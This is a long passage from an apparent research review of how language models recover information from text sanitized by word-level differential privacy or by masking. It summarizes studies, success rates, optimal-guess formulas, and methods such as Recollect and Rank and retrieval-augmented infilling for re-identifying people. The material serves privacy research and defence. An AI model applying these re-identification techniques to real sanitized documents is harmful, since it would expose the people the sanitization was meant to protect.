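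On Wikipedia passages at ε = 12, success with the OPT models rose from 24.0% at 350 million parameters to 60.9% at 1.3 billion and 63.8% at 6.7 billion. Success with the three Pythia models did not improve with size: it was 51.2% at 1.4 billion parameters, 49.9% at 2.8 billion and 49.4% at 6.9 billion. On emails from the energy company Enron, success with the same Pythia models did rise with size, from 46.4% to 50.0% and then 56.3%.

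Pythia also appears to improve on web pages, from 31.7% to 33.8% and then 49.4%, but the last figure is doubtful. The success rate, recall and precision given for Pythia 6.9B on web pages at ε = 12 match its Wikipedia figures to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

Later work on prompted models has not settled how success varies with model size. Meisenbacher and colleagues attacked MadLib and three other word-level methods with four newer models but deliberately left out small ones, which they expected to be weaker.

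### What "newer" means for the commercial models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published parameter counts for these models, so the results cannot show an effect of size. They also provide little evidence about the effect of age, because all seven models have version names dated between January and June 2024. "ChatGPT-4" was the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, about five weeks older than the version of ChatGPT-4o in the experiment.

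Success tracked a model's price tier more closely than its version date. Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude 3 model, succeeded on 64.4% of passages at ε = 12, while Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive, succeeded on 93.0%, even though its version is dated a week earlier. A more expensive model may be larger, but its developer may also have trained it for longer or on different text.

Comparing models of the same size or tier gives better evidence that newer models recover more. Llama 3 70B, released about nine months after Llama 2 70B, did better by 10.2 points at ε = 12 and 15.5 at ε = 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its mid-tier predecessor, Claude 3 Sonnet, by 8.1 points at ε = 12 and 19.0 at ε = 8, and roughly matched the more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

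In some cases, smaller, newer models roughly matched a much larger, older one. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B at ε = 12, and Llama 3 8B had a higher success rate than Llama 2 70B at ε = 8 (51.1% to 44.0%). Both leads are under two standard errors, so they may be due to chance.

### Where the trend weakens

At ε = 4, success shows hardly any trend with model size. Llama 3 8B succeeded on 23 passages and the 70B version on 17, a difference of about one standard error. The smaller Gemma succeeded on none and the larger on one. For a count of zero, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize the formula for this reason and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 1.3% for the smaller Gemma and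 0.1% to 2.0% for the larger, so the data do not show a difference between them.

A success rate of around 10% at ε = 4 may not require much ability. At this setting, the smallest fine-tuned OPT model reached 11.2% on the unseen WikiMIA passages, close to Claude 3 Opus's 12.0% on the older ones, while the largest OPT model reached 4.3%. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, is unlikely to have inferred the missing items from text that garbled. It was probably right some of the time by guessing common tagged items, such as "two" or "first".

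At ε = 8, ChatGPT-4 did slightly better than ChatGPT-4o (68.0% to 65.5%), but the difference was only 0.6 standard errors and could well be chance. Its lead was much clearer on paraphrased text. At a temperature of 1.0, ChatGPT-4 succeeded on 20.4% of passages and ChatGPT-4o on 8.8%, a gap of four standard errors. ChatGPT-4 also led at temperatures of 1.5 (26.4% to 14.1%) and 2.0 (19.4% to 11.3%).

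The newer model, ChatGPT-4o, may have changed the paraphrases less, and returning a paraphrase almost unchanged recovers nothing. The ratings are consistent with this. ChatGPT-4o's replies scored slightly higher than ChatGPT-4's for agreement with the original. ChatGPT-3.5's replies scored highest, although it succeeded on only 9.2% of passages at a temperature of 1.0.

Llama 3 70B sometimes replaced correct details with wrong ones. The paraphrase of the Eurovision passage correctly placed the 2014 contest in Copenhagen, but the model's reconstruction described the 2013 contest in Malmö, with a different winning song and host broadcaster. Document success and recall do not penalize such errors. Llama 3 70B had a success rate of 27.8% at a temperature of 1.5, the third-highest of the 14 models.

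On paraphrased text, the largest model in each of the three families with public weights still beat the smallest at every temperature.

### Recovering one detail or most of them

As noise increases, recall falls faster than document success. When ε decreased from 12 to 8, Claude 3 Opus's document success rate dropped from 93.0% to 78.9%, while its recall fell by almost half, from 56.7% to 29.3%.

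Recall also distinguishes the strongest models better than document success does, because their success rates are close to the maximum. At ε = 12, Opus was only 1.8 points ahead of ChatGPT-4o in document success but 10 points ahead in recall. The benefit of size in Llama 3 also looks larger in recall, which rose by about half from 8B to 70B, while document success rose by about a fifth. Standard errors for recall can't be calculated because its variation between passages is unknown.

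Opus recovered nothing from 20 of the 284 passages at ε = 12. If each passage had five missing details and Opus had an independent 56.7% chance of restoring each one, it would have failed completely on only about four passages. This suggests that Opus tended to recover the details in a passage together, as it would if it recognized some events and not others. The same pattern could also arise if some passages had only one or two missing details, and Pang and colleagues do not report how many each passage had.

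The 2024 experiment compared the recovery of different types of detail, such as people and organizations, for only one model, ChatGPT-4, at ε = 8, so it is unclear whether the stronger models' higher recall came from names or from less sensitive items such as dates and numbers.

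## How much protection word-level noise gives

Differential privacy only limits how far the sanitized text can shift an attacker's odds. At the privacy budgets in Pang and colleagues' experiment, that limit is so loose that an attacker can recover a great deal without exceeding it. Their attack therefore doesn't break the guarantee, although their statement that language models can "invert non-invertible DP outputs" makes it sound as if it does.

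Nothing that an attacker does with the noisy text afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Let M be the noise and let g be any later computation, such as sending the noisy text to a language model. For any possible reply t,

Pr[g(M(x)) = t] = Σ_z Pr[M(x) = z] · Pr[g(z) = t]

Each Pr[M(x) = z] is at most e^(ε·d(x,x′)) times Pr[M(x′) = z], so the sum is at most that factor times Pr[g(M(x′)) = t]. The bound on the noisy text therefore also applies to the model's reply, whatever the model's size. This is called the post-processing property.

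The proof assumes that g is the same whether the original was x or x′. A model trained on the original text breaks this assumption, since different text would have given it different weights. Training on the text in effect releases it a second time, without noise, and the guarantee does not cover that release. Pang and colleagues assume the model was trained on the original text, so their success rates are not evidence against the proof.

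### From one word to a whole text

MadLib adds noise to each word separately, and the words' privacy budgets add up, which is called composition. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) shows that a text of n words can use a total budget of nε. For the 64-word passages in the 2024 experiment, ε = 12 gives a total of 768. If that were an ordinary privacy budget, an output could be e^768, or about 10^333, times as likely under one original as under another.

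Under metric privacy, the bound also depends on the distance between words. *1-Diffractor* (2024), which introduced a faster word-level method, proves that for two texts of equal length the exponent is ε times the sum of the distances between their corresponding words. The exponent is therefore 768 only if those distances add up to 64, for example if all 64 words differ and each pair is at distance 1. If two passages differ only in the name of a city, and the two cities are at distance 5, the exponent is 12 × 5 = 60, however long the passages are. That is far below 768, but e^60 is still about 10^26.

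Mattern and colleagues argue that the distance term obscures how the privacy budget grows with text length. Longer texts tend to be farther apart, so the bound gets looser while the published ε stays small. They also note that the guarantee covers only texts with the same number of words. MadLib's output has as many words as its input, so anyone who sees the output can tell how many words the original had.

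A privacy budget (ε) small enough to give strong protection would destroy the text. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (2018) compares two four-word documents at an average distance of 2.816 per word. At ε = 1/16, the probability of any output differs between them by a factor of at most e^(4 × 2.816/16), or about 2. At ε = 12, the limit is about 10^58. But with Pang and colleagues' 50-dimensional vectors, noise at ε = 1/16 would move each word an average distance of 800, compared with 4.2 at ε = 12, so the output would be random words.

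Researchers therefore use larger budgets and judge each one relative to the others. *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) labels ε = 5 "high privacy", 10 "moderate" and 25 "low". Mattern and colleagues, who tested whether noise hides who wrote film and business reviews, concluded that budgets of 8 or 10 protect little. The two papers also give different estimates of how often MadLib changes a word's grammatical category at ε = 10. One estimate is 7.8% and the other is 45.1%, perhaps partly because the papers counted changes differently.

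Such a loose bound doesn't show that the text actually leaks that much. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, measured leakage directly for six methods of rewriting text, though not MadLib. They gave a language model a rewritten text and two candidate originals and asked which was the source. At the same nominal ε, the model did little better than guessing with some methods and was often right with others. Some of this gap arose because some methods state ε per word and others per sentence, but the methods ranked much the same after Li and colleagues converted ε to a common unit.

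### The best possible guess

How well could any attacker do? Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best strategy for someone who knows the sanitizer's probabilities. Given a noisy word y and no context, the attacker should choose the original word x with the largest value of

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x)

The first factor is the chance that the noise turns x into y, and the second is how common x is. The proof is short. Any other strategy, including a random one, succeeds with a probability that is an average over the candidates, and an average can't exceed its largest member. If the attacker also sees the surrounding noisy words c, the best choice has the largest value of

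Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y)

where the new factor is the chance of seeing those surroundings if the original word was x.

Suppose the noisy version of the harbour pilot sentence contains "a marina pilot near utrecht", and the original city can only be Rotterdam, a seaport, or Utrecht, an inland city. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Utrecht | Rotterdam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before seeing the text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
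| Chance that the noise outputs "utrecht" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability from that word alone | 86% | 14% |
| Relative chance of the surrounding words | 1 | 50 |
| Probability with context | 11% | 89% |

The noisy city name favours the wrong answer by 6 to 1, but "marina pilot" favours Rotterdam, the correct answer, by 50 to 1. Together, the two clues give odds of about 8 to 1 for Rotterdam.

Context can also raise the evidence about a word above the limit its own ε suggests. In *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with two secret words that differ 98% of the time. With ε = 1 and a distance of 1, a noisy word may shift the odds by a factor of at most e, or 2.72. Each noisy word alone stays within that limit, shifting them by 2.57, but together the two shift the odds on the first secret by 6.33. This is still below the two-word limit of e²,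 or 7.39, so composition holds, but the single-word limit understates the evidence about the first secret. Chen and colleagues prove that the single-word limit carries over to a whole text if the words are independent, but words in real sentences rarely are.

Chen and colleagues also trained three kinds of neural network to undo such noise in news articles and reviews. By their estimate, the evidence exceeded the single-word limit in 9% to 22% of sampled cases. They found the most violations in news articles with a transformer, the most modern of the three designs, but it had no consistent lead on film reviews. These percentages are rough because they depend on how the researchers converted each network's single best guess into probabilities.

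A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities in the formulas. Tong and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 sentences similar to the target text. They counted how common each word was, kept the ten most likely original words for each noisy word, and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge which candidate fit the surrounding text. Their attack helps show what a prompted model could gain from context, although it doesn't use prompting itself.

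They tested two sanitizers, SanText+ and CusText+, which replace words with randomly drawn candidates, favouring those similar to the original. On film review sentences sanitized by CusText+ at ε = 4, the full attack recovered 50.3% of the words. They report a 46.4% improvement over the best earlier attack, which must be a relative gain, so the earlier attack recovered about 34%. Their attack recovered about 47% without context, so most of the improvement came from word frequencies and knowledge of the sanitizer. Using BERT to account for context added only about three points.

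Context probably matters more when there is more noise. For SanText+ at ε = 2, Tong and colleagues' estimate of the best possible score was 30.1% higher with context than without, apparently in relative terms. For people's names in Yelp reviews at ε = 1, the estimate with context was nearly double the score of the earlier attack.

These results have two limitations. The success rate formula covers every sanitized position, so it appears to include words that the noise left unchanged, whereas Pang and colleagues excluded such words. The new attacks also did only about as well as the earlier ones when the attacker's sample sentences came from a different kind of text.

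The theory sets a limit on what a larger model can gain. A model of any size that hasn't seen the original text can't beat the best guess on average, although a larger one may get closer by estimating the probabilities better. The exact limit is unknown. Tong and colleagues put it at 52.5% for CusText+ at ε = 4, but they used BERT to estimate the context factor there too, so a stronger model might exceed that figure. The limit doesn't apply to a model that has memorized the text, because that model gives one candidate a probability close to 1 from the start.

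### Prompted reconstruction of reviews, posts and emails

Meisenbacher and colleagues followed up Tong's work by using prompted language models instead of a fine-tuned one. They sanitized 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 709 posts by 50 members of a mental health forum, and 12,283 emails by 28 Enron employees. They used four sanitizers, which were SanText+, MadLib (which they call CMP), the Mahalanobis variant of MadLib, and 1-Diffractor, which arranges the vocabulary along a line and replaces each word with the one a random distance away.

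Every text in a collection got the same total privacy budget, divided evenly among its words. Yelp reviews average about 209 words, so a base budget of ε = 10 per word gave each review a total of 2,086. A 100-word review then got about 21 per word and a 400-word review about 5. This makes the formal guarantees comparable, but words in long texts receive much more noise.

The prompt contained three pairs of sanitized and original texts and an instruction to produce a coherent original of the same length. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two with public weights, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The two public-weight models were not run on Yelp.

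Meisenbacher and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each text was to its original, on a scale where 1 is identical, and how often a trained classifier could identify the author. They did not count recovered names or places. One attacker trained the classifier on original texts, while the other knew the sanitizer and trained it on texts treated the same way as the target. The table shows the results for MadLib before and after reconstruction by GPT-4o-mini. On the original texts, the classifier identified the right author 95.0% of the time for Yelp and 38.0% for Enron.

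| Texts and base ε | Similarity | Author named, trained on originals (%) | Author named, trained on treated texts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, 1 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 20.2 → 11.3 | 73.5 → 25.6 |
| Yelp, 10 | 0.45 → 0.53 | 34.1 → 32.1 | 76.0 → 50.6 |
| Yelp, 20 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 55.9 → 52.5 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Enron, 1 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 7.0 → 9.9 | 20.9 → 12.7 |
| Enron, 10 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 11.9 → 23.1 | 28.4 → 25.5 |
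| Enron, 20 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 14.7 → 29.5 | 33.3 → 31.2 |

Similarity rose on Yelp and hardly changed on Enron. Even a large rise doesn't necessarily mean that a model recovered anything. On mental health posts at ε = 1, Llama 3.3 raised similarity from 0.08 to 0.41. But Meisenbacher and colleagues also measured how easily a text can be matched to its own original among all the others. On that scale, 0 is a perfect match and 0.5 is roughly chance, and the score stayed at 0.41. The three examples in the prompt probably indicated that the texts were forum posts about mental health, and Llama generated plausible ones.

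Meisenbacher and colleagues call the authorship results a double-edged sword. Reconstruction helped the attacker who had trained on original Enron emails, roughly doubling the success rate at ε = 10 and 20. A classifier trained on ordinary English performs poorly on scrambled text, and the language model makes the text ordinary again. The attacker who had trained on treated texts usually did worse after reconstruction, and much worse on Yelp. MadLib preserves word order, punctuation and length, which can identify a writer, but a language model replaces much of this with its own style. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar but weaker effect on the second attacker and slightly helped the first on most of the Yelp tests.

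Reconstruction looks less dangerous if the attacker can choose the best method. To write the examples in the prompt, an attacker must know the sanitizer and its budget, and anyone who knows these can also train a classifier on noisy text. On Enron at ε = 10, that classifier identified 28.4% of authors without a language model, more than either attacker did after reconstruction. The same is true of MadLib at every budget on both Yelp and Enron, whichever model did the reconstruction. SanText+ was an exception. On Enron at a base ε of 2, reconstruction with GPT-4o-mini raised the better attacker's score from 17.5% to 22.2%, although the 17.5% figure varied by about four points between training runs.

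The mental health posts provide almost no evidence about authorship. The test set had only about 71 posts, and the classifier got 17 of them right (23.9%) on the originals and in nearly every test with treated training texts. It had apparently learned to predict the most frequent author every time.

Those posts do provide the only informative evidence of how much reconstruction reduces the text's usefulness. A classifier that sorted them into four topics, such as anxiety and depression, was right 71.8% of the time on the originals, 63.4% after MadLib at ε = 10, and 51.6% after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the noisy text. The last drop is only about eight posts, but rewriting lowered the score in almost every comparison. On Yelp, the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, and accuracy stayed near 93% throughout because nearly all the reviews were positive.

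Meisenbacher and colleagues score the trade-off between privacy and usefulness as the share of the original accuracy that remains minus the share of the attacker's original success that remains. For rewritten mental health posts, the published scores match this formula only when it uses the noisy text's accuracy instead of the rewritten text's, so they leave out the accuracy lost in rewriting. For GPT-4o-mini and MadLib at ε = 10, the published score is 0.00, but using the rewritten text's accuracy gives −0.16.

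The four models come from four different families, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. Meisenbacher and colleagues also acknowledge that all the texts were public and the models may have trained on them.

### Rewriting before release

Meisenbacher and colleagues advise data holders to reconstruct the texts themselves. A holder would sanitize the texts with a fairly low ε, try several language models, choose the one that best balances privacy and usefulness, and publish only that model's rewritten versions.

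Rewriting is sound in principle because, by the post-processing property, it can't weaken the formal guarantee, and a model that has never seen the originals can't add information about them. The Yelp results suggest that the practical benefit can be large. Reducing MadLib's ε from 10 to 1 lowered the stronger attacker's success only from 76.0% to 73.5%, while rewriting at ε = 10 lowered it to 50.6%. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in DP-BART, which adds noise to a numerical summary of a sentence and then generates new text from it. With little noise, an attacker could almost always match the noisy summary to its source but had little success with the generated text. However, the generated text was also less useful because it had often drifted into generic content.

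The holder has to take some care to keep the formal guarantee. The three examples in Meisenbacher and colleagues' prompt included original texts from the same collection, and a model could copy details from them into its output. Public or invented examples would avoid this. Choosing a model by testing it on the private originals also makes the output depend slightly on them, which the post-processing proof doesn't cover. A holder who uses a commercial model sends the provider the noisy text, which the rewriting is supposed to keep from attackers. Meisenbacher and colleagues note that models with public weights avoid this problem because they can run locally.

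Rewriting sanitized text fluently also makes the changes introduced by the noise harder to notice. GPT-4o-mini turned an Enron email about weekend plans, sanitized by MadLib at ε = 1, into a passage about a prosciutto party and pesticides in Colorado. A reader might believe the rewritten version, whereas the scrambled one is obviously not a real email. If the original were a mental health post, the rewrite could make false statements about a real person's condition.

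The most serious risk is that the model restores true information that the noise removed. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Its method uses noise to replace individual letters, then has a remote language model repair the text. The model restored sensitive words about as often as random guessing would. But a model that recognizes the subject, as several did with the Eurovision passage, can put back the names that the noise removed, and the holder would then publish them. Authorship tests would not detect this, so a holder would need to compare the names, places and dates in each rewritten text with those in the original before releasing it.

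## Masked names and the problem of texts the model already knew

Masking shows a reader where the missing items were and leaves the rest of the text intact. Several research teams have reported that language models can fill many of the gaps correctly. Ochs and Habernal argue that these reports greatly overstate the weakness of masking. In the attacks they examined, either the model had probably trained on the removed information or the researchers running the attack had supplied it in other documents.

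Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's original texts or the facts in them. Recalling the wording of those texts doesn't help a model with a new document, but knowing facts about the new document's subject can.

### Celebrities

Patsakis and Lykousas (*Man vs the machine*, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 could name celebrities from masked descriptions. The descriptions came from the developers of Textwash, a free masking tool, who had asked 200 people to describe celebrities from a list of 20 who were well known in Britain. Textwash replaced names, places, dates, pronouns and other details with tags in all 1,080 descriptions. Patsakis and Lykousas deleted the tags, told the model that the person was a celebrity and asked for the most likely name. Its first answer was right for 784 descriptions, or 72.6%, and a second guess raised the total to 79.7%. Human readers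 in the Textwash study had identified 26.4%.

Ochs and Habernal give the success rate of this attack as 59% and describe the texts as rewritten Wikipedia biographies, but neither detail matches the original study. The 59% appears to come from a follow-up test on the 784 descriptions from which GPT-3.5 had already correctly identified the person. Patsakis and Lykousas asked the model to list every identifying word in the unmasked versions, deleted those words and tried again. GPT-3.5 still named the right person in 459 cases, or 58.5%.

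Surrogates gave more protection, but only until the researchers changed the prompt. In the journal version, *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, they filled the gaps with random false details. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 identified nobody. It either repeated the false name or responded that the description made no sense, for example because a ten-year-old could not be married with two children. When the researchers told it to ignore names, dates and numbers and focus on details such as career and achievements, it named 50.4% of the celebrities on the first attempt. More plausible surrogates might have misled it more often.

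GPT-3.5 seems to have used facts about the celebrities rather than memorized text. In one example, Patsakis and Lykousas asked it for all the missing details in a description of an actress, and it got 20 of 23 right. Two of the three errors were brand names, where the description had Vogue and Chanel and the model supplied two other brands she had also advertised. After the model kept confusing J. K. Rowling with the singer Sam Smith, the researchers found that eight descriptions were mislabeled in the answer key.

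Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested the role of wording more directly. They sampled about 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, masked only the subject's name and gave models the first 1,000 characters, either in the original wording or paraphrased. Each model had five guesses, and a guess counted as correct if any part of the name was right. Five of the better models with public weights averaged 35% on the originals and 33% on the paraphrases. When the models were given eight sentences instead of 1,000 characters, the averages were 33% and 28%, but the paraphrased sentences were about a third shorter and so contained less information. Exact wording therefore explains little of the models' success. Paraphrases may still follow the order of the original article, so the test does not fully separate memory of an article from knowledge of its subject.

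Ochs and Habernal also object that fame distorts the celebrity test. They show that a masked description of Emma Watson, an actress and activist known for one film franchise, also fits Angelina Jolie. Whether the answer "Emma Watson" is correct therefore depends on whom the writer had in mind. Guessing the more likely candidate is sensible and not a fault in the attack, but it means the success rate applies only to people about as famous as the 20 in the sample. The rate can't be used to estimate the risk to a private person.

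Larger models generally did better on the Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of them, and GPT-3.5 for 52%. The published scores imply that GPT-4 got the surname right about 62% of the time. Within families of public models, success rose with size but on average levelled off at around 3 billion parameters. Google's Flan-T5, for example, went from 35% at 3 billion to 37% at 11 billion. Instruction-tuned models did much better than untuned models with the same earlier training. The untuned versions presumably retained much the same facts but often failed to follow the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

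### Models trained on the original texts

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, studied a case where the model has certainly seen the original texts. A company fine-tunes a model on private documents and offers access to it, and an attacker who has masked copies of those documents uses the model to restore the names. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues text but does not follow instructions.

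The attack has the model continue the text from just before the gap and collects 64 candidate names from the results. It then inserts each name into the sentence and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. To compare the candidates, the attacker needs the model's next-word probabilities. The table shows the percentage of masked personal names that the attack restored at each model size.

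| Texts | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 774 million | 1.6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European court cases | 2.3 | 3.4 | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| Enron emails | 6.3 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| Reviews of health services | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |

Larger models mostly leaked more, but on the court cases the second-largest leaked the most. When the researchers fine-tuned that model on masked court cases instead of the originals, it restored 0% of the names. Ochs and Habernal conclude that the names had come from the model's memory of its fine-tuning data and that the attack reveals no weakness in masking.

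They are right about where the names came from, but the 0% does not show that masked text reveals nothing. Lukas and colleagues wanted to measure only what fine-tuning had added, so they excluded every name that GPT-2 could guess before fine-tuning. This removed names that the model could infer from the surrounding text. In one of their examples, the recipient's name is masked in an email, but the address of a homepage containing it is left in. GPT-2 is also far weaker than later models at using such clues.

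Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, developed a stronger version of this attack, called Recollect and Rank. In the recollection step, the attacker gives the fine-tuned model the whole masked text and asks it to reproduce the text with the gaps filled. Unlike simple continuation, this lets the model use the words on both sides of a gap. The attacker repeats the request 40 times and collects the proposed items. This step requires only ordinary prompts.

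The ranking step requires more access. The attacker inserts each candidate into the text and calculates

C = (L − (L_r + b)) / (L_r + b)

L is the fine-tuned model's average loss per token from the gap onward, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. L_r is the same quantity for the base model, before fine-tuning, and b is a constant chosen for each type of model. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest C. A low C suggests that fine-tuning made that version of the text more predictable, as it would if the model had trained on it. The attacker needs token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and must run the base model locally.

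On European court cases, Recollect and Rank restored 25.7% of masked items with Llama 3.1 8B and 14.8% with Llama 3.2 3B. Asking the models to fill each gap restored 6.1% and 3.6%. Ranking by L alone restored 25.6% with the larger Llama, so an attacker who has token probabilities could do almost as well without the locally run base model. Places were easier to restore than people's names, probably because there are fewer places than names and large cities come up often.

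Meng and colleagues attribute larger models' advantage to better memory for their training texts. However, the gap between the two Llamas was much smaller on a collection of synthetic texts (28.9% versus 26.5%). The accuracy figures also cover only fine-tuned models, so they don't show how many items each model could have inferred from context before fine-tuning. That number may also increase with model size.

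### Attackers with background documents

An attacker can also look for the missing information in other documents, but Nyffenegger and colleagues first tested models without them. They asked several models to name people in 7,673 masked rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court from 2019. Only two small models trained on legal texts named anyone correctly, and they named just one person. This is weak evidence about more capable models, because the researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. They suggest these replies may reflect OpenAI's privacy training.

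They then worked with seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand from news reports. They gathered about 100 related articles for each ruling, partly by searching for the person's name, and added 1,000 unrelated articles. For each ruling, GPT-3.5 wrote a summary, search software found the five most similar passages in the articles, and GPT-4 used the summary and passages to propose a name. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people. When GPT-3.5 did the last step instead, it identified four.

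The 95% Wilson interval for five out of seven runs from 36% to 92%. That range applies only to rulings that people can identify from the news, because the researchers chose the rulings for that reason. They also used the answers to gather the articles. An attacker with a complete news archive would have the same articles but would need to find them among far more unrelated ones. The difference of one ruling between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is not useful evidence about the effect of model size.

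In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) systematically varied the background documents. Their software fills the gaps one at a time. It retrieves passages that may help with each gap, and a language model uses them to propose the missing item. They tested a 335-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for this task, and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that they only prompted. The table shows the percentage of masked items restored exactly.

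| Background documents | Wikipedia biographies, small model | Court cases, small model | Court cases, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| General documents | 7.6 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| General documents and the other originals | 9.6 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| All of these and the original of the text itself | 80.1 | 66.0 | 37.3 |

With the original available, the system mainly has to find the right passage and copy from it. The 80% figure therefore measures how well the system searches, not how well masking works against someone who lacks the original.

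The results without background documents are a problem for Ochs and Habernal's argument. They consider it very likely that both models had trained on the original Wikipedia and court texts, and Charpentier and Lison acknowledge the possibility. If so, the training helped remarkably little, since neither model restored a single direct identifier exactly in the 127 court cases without background documents. At least at these sizes, models can evidently train on a text and still be unable to recall its details from a masked copy.

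Some of the general documents for the court cases were about the test cases themselves. Besides 28,569 summaries and reports from the court, they included three articles that Mistral had generated about each test case, such as an invented news report. The attacker could therefore get some of the missing items from a summary of the original. Ochs and Habernal also point out that one of the names restored with the help of other cases belonged to a Polish government agent who appeared in several of them. They argue that the annotators should not have labelled his name as private, because he was a public official.

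Mistral did worse than the much smaller model when the original was available, mostly because of the scoring. Mistral often reworded items, and a reworded item does not count as an exact match. With partial credit for correct words, Mistral scores 70% and the smaller model 75%.

Masked text can also narrow down a person's identity even when a model fails to fill the gaps. Charpentier and Lison trained another small model to rank the names of the people in all 127 court cases. Given only the masked text, it ranked the right person in the top ten for 28.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for random ranking. Filling the gaps without background documents raised the top-ten rate only from 28.3% to 32.3%.

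Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, later attacked the same court cases with Qwen3 4B, a newer model. Each filled gap becomes context for the next, so an early mistake can cause others. To reduce this problem, they filled the gaps in several different orders and combined the answers by weighted vote. The score of a candidate c is

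A(c) = Σ p_i

where the sum covers the runs that proposed c, and p_i is the probability that the model assigned to it in run i. With general background documents, voting raised the share of exact matches from 11.5% for a single random order to 14.5%.

Charpentier and Lison also tried a version of Qwen3 trained to reason before it answers. With voting, it restored 15.3% of items from general documents, hardly more than the ordinary version. With the originals available, it restored 57.2%, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary version. Reasoning helped mainly when the supplied documents contained the answer, and it took about 25 times as long. They tested only one model size and suggest that the gains might shrink in larger models.

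### A test on text the model had probably not seen

Ochs and Habernal ran their own attack on documents that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. They used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. One set of documents contained transcripts of 41 travel videos posted on YouTube in the following two months. Each video had fewer than 100 views, which made it less likely that the model had trained on earlier videos from the same channel.

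The other set consisted of 28 Czech court notices from October 2018. Czech courts post such notices online for at most 30 days and then delete the links, but the courts had left these files on the server, where Ochs and Habernal found them by luck. A training crawl is unlikely to have collected them during those 30 days. Ochs and Habernal machine-translated the notices into English.

They masked both sets with Presidio, leaving a separate numbered gap for each masked item. They used a single prompt to have the model list any clues left in the text and then propose three candidates for each gap. An item counted as restored if one of the three matched it exactly.

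| | Travel videos | Court notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked items | 1,120 | 805 |
| All items restored | 19.1% | 5.5% |
| Highest share in one document | 51.5% | 36.4% |
| Documents with nothing restored | 10 of 41 | 11 of 28 |
| Locations | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Organizations | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| Personal names | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| Nationalities, religions and political groups | 29.4% | 0% |
| Dates and times | 25.0% | 0% |

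Some of these percentages are based on very few items. The transcripts contained only four masked dates or times, so 25% means the model restored one of them. The model restored no phone numbers, email addresses or web addresses in either set.

The 0.8% of personal names that the model restored in the court notices amounts to two out of 243. Ochs and Habernal trace both to a document in which one person certified three times that it was a true copy. Presidio masked the person's name twice but missed it once, and the model copied it into the two gaps. The counts imply that the model restored no other name in any of the notices. This failure is easy to prevent, because software that finds a name once can search for it in the rest of the document.

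In the video transcripts, the model restored 17 of 110 names (15.5%), mostly those of public or religious figures such as Buddha and the classical Japanese writer Murasaki Shikibu. It did not recover the names of video makers who introduced themselves. Presidio masks every name it detects, including those of historical figures, so this rate greatly overstates the risk to the people in the videos.

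Places were easier to recover because the speakers described what they saw. In one transcript, Presidio masked "New York" and "Times Square" but left the name of a gift shop, "I Love NY", and a remark about giant billboards and crowds. From these, the model inferred the city and then several other places. Ochs and Habernal call this a domino effect, since identifying a country or city also makes it easier to guess a nationality.

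In that transcript, the model restored five of the 17 masked items exactly. It would have had seven if the researchers had accepted "New York City" for "New York" and "M&M's World" for "M&M's". It restored none of the four personal names. Exact matching understates what a reader would learn from the answers, but the scoring also allowed three guesses, which overstates it because an attacker cannot tell which of the three is right.

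The test shows that a model can restore some masked details without having seen the document, but it does not establish a general rate. Ochs and Habernal used one model and one prompt, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might restore more. The translation may also have affected the results for the court notices, since some Czech names stayed in the text and may have caused errors in Presidio's English software.

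### Why a common name is easy to guess

When a Czech notice gave no clue to a masked name, the model proposed very common names, such as Jan Novák. None of them occurred in the 28 notices, but some would in a large enough collection. If a model always proposed the same three names, and one person in 2,000 had one of them, it would get about five of 10,000 masked names right without using the documents. Ochs and Habernal call it paradoxical that people with the most common names appear to be at the greatest risk, although their names identify them least.

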